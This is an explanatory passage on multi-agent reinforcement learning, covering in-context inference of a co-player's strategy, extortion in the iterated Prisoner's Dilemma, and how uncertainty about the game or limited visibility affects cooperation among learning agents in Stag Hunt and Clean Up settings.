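### Inferring a co-player's strategy during a game

Reciprocity requires an agent to recognise how a partner responds to its behaviour. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

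Each agent sees both players' previous moves, listed with its own first, and remembers the whole game. It isn't told what kind of opponent it faces. During training, it plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents, each with five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

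The agent's network weights stay fixed during a game, so it can adapt only through its memory. A single defection can be a useful test of how the opponent responds. If the opponent copies the agent's last move, the agent earns 2 and then −1 before cooperation resumes, instead of 1 in each round, so the test lowers its total by 1 point. If the opponent always cooperates, the agent can keep defecting and earn 2 points per round.

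Weis and colleagues found that agents trained against the simple opponents learned to identify an opponent and adapt within a game. This made them vulnerable to extortion, in which an opponent responds to their moves in a way that pushes them to cooperate more than it does. In one version, the extorting agent averaged about 1.25 points per round, more than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual cooperation. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. This was less reliable with a standard learning algorithm, because some pairs later returned to defection.

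With the full mixture of opponents, agents trained with either of two algorithms learned to cooperate. Two changes made them defect instead:

- **Removing the need to infer.** The researchers told the agent at the start of each game whether it faced a learning agent or a simple opponent and, for a simple opponent, gave it the exact probabilities.
- **Removing the simple opponents.** Agents that trained only with another learning agent had little reason to learn how to recognise different strategies.

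In the first case, agents were worse off with more information. They no longer had to adapt during the game, so a partner could not influence them by responding to their behaviour. The label may also have let them learn a separate strategy for each kind of opponent, so that what they learned against simple opponents did not carry over to the other kind.

These agents saw every move and had to infer only the strategy behind it. In Clean Up, A's small field of view might prevent it from seeing whether B responded to its behaviour at all, so it is an open question whether the same process would produce cooperation there.

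### A game where knowing less helps

Hiding part of the environment's state can also help agents cooperate. In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, Barfuss and Mann (2021) calculated how simple learning agents behave when their observations are unreliable. In one example, two agents, A and B, play either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, with equal probability. The table shows A's payoffs, as given by Barfuss and Mann (2022) in *Non-linear dynamics of multi-agent reinforcement learning in partially observable environments*. B's payoffs are symmetrical.

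| Moves | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only A defects | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Only B defects | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

What the agents learn depends on which of them can tell the games apart.

1. **Both can.** In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays 1 point more whatever the partner does, so both defect and earn 0. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating with a cooperator pays 5 instead of 2, so both can settle on cooperation. They average 2.5 points.
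2. **Neither can.** Each agent has to choose one move for both games, so only the average payoffs matter. Against a cooperator, cooperating pays 5 and defecting pays 4. Mutual cooperation is now stable in both games, and both agents average 5.
3. **Only A can.** A defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates in the Stag Hunt. B averages 2 points if it always cooperates, $(-1+5)/2$, and 1 point if it always defects, $(0+2)/2$, so B cooperates. A averages 5.5 points at B's expense.

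Partial uncertainty about the game can be enough to make cooperation the better response to a cooperator. If each agent misidentifies the game with probability $\nu$, an agent that sees what looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma gets an average of $6(1-\nu) + 2\nu = 6 - 4\nu$ points by defecting against a cooperator. Once $\nu$ exceeds 0.25, this is less than the 5 points from cooperating. Barfuss and Mann's agents sometimes explore inferior moves, so their behaviour need not change at exactly this point. In the *Uncertain Social Dilemma* examples in the documentation for pyCRLD, a software package that includes the game, an error rate of 0.2 changes the learning process little, while 0.45 has a clear effect.

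Uncertainty makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Mutual defection is also stable when neither agent can identify the game, so agents that start out too uncooperative still end up with a reward of 0. Low levels of noise reduce the average reward because agents still defect whenever they think they see a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they sometimes mistake another game for one.

The benefit is also hard to preserve if agents can choose whether to look. If neither looks, both earn 5, but an agent that looks alone earns 5.5 and leaves its partner with 2. The partner does better by looking too, which brings both down to 2.5. Choosing whether to look is therefore itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Barfuss and Mann suggest that an outside authority may have to control the flow of information to keep both agents equally uninformed.

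The other examples do not show that hiding information generally helps. In a competitive game, enough noise stabilised learning, but both players averaged zero reward either way. When a single agent harvested a renewable resource, a few simplified views of the stock raised the agent's reward by about 1%, but most lowered it. In a navigation task, an agent without memory received about a tenth as much reward with a partial view as with a full one.

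### More visibility in Clean Up

In the uncertain dilemma, the agents do not know which game they are playing, whereas a small window in Clean Up mainly hides who is cleaning and how much waste is left. If A knew the map and learned everyone's world positions, it could see who spends time at the river. A could then clean when those agents rest, or stop cleaning for agents that never help. It could also stay in the orchard whenever another agent is at the river. More visibility in social dilemmas can therefore support exploitation as well as reciprocity. Anyone testing a position cue has to report each agent's return, since the poorest agent in Mohamed and colleagues' most productive Clean Up group earned nothing.
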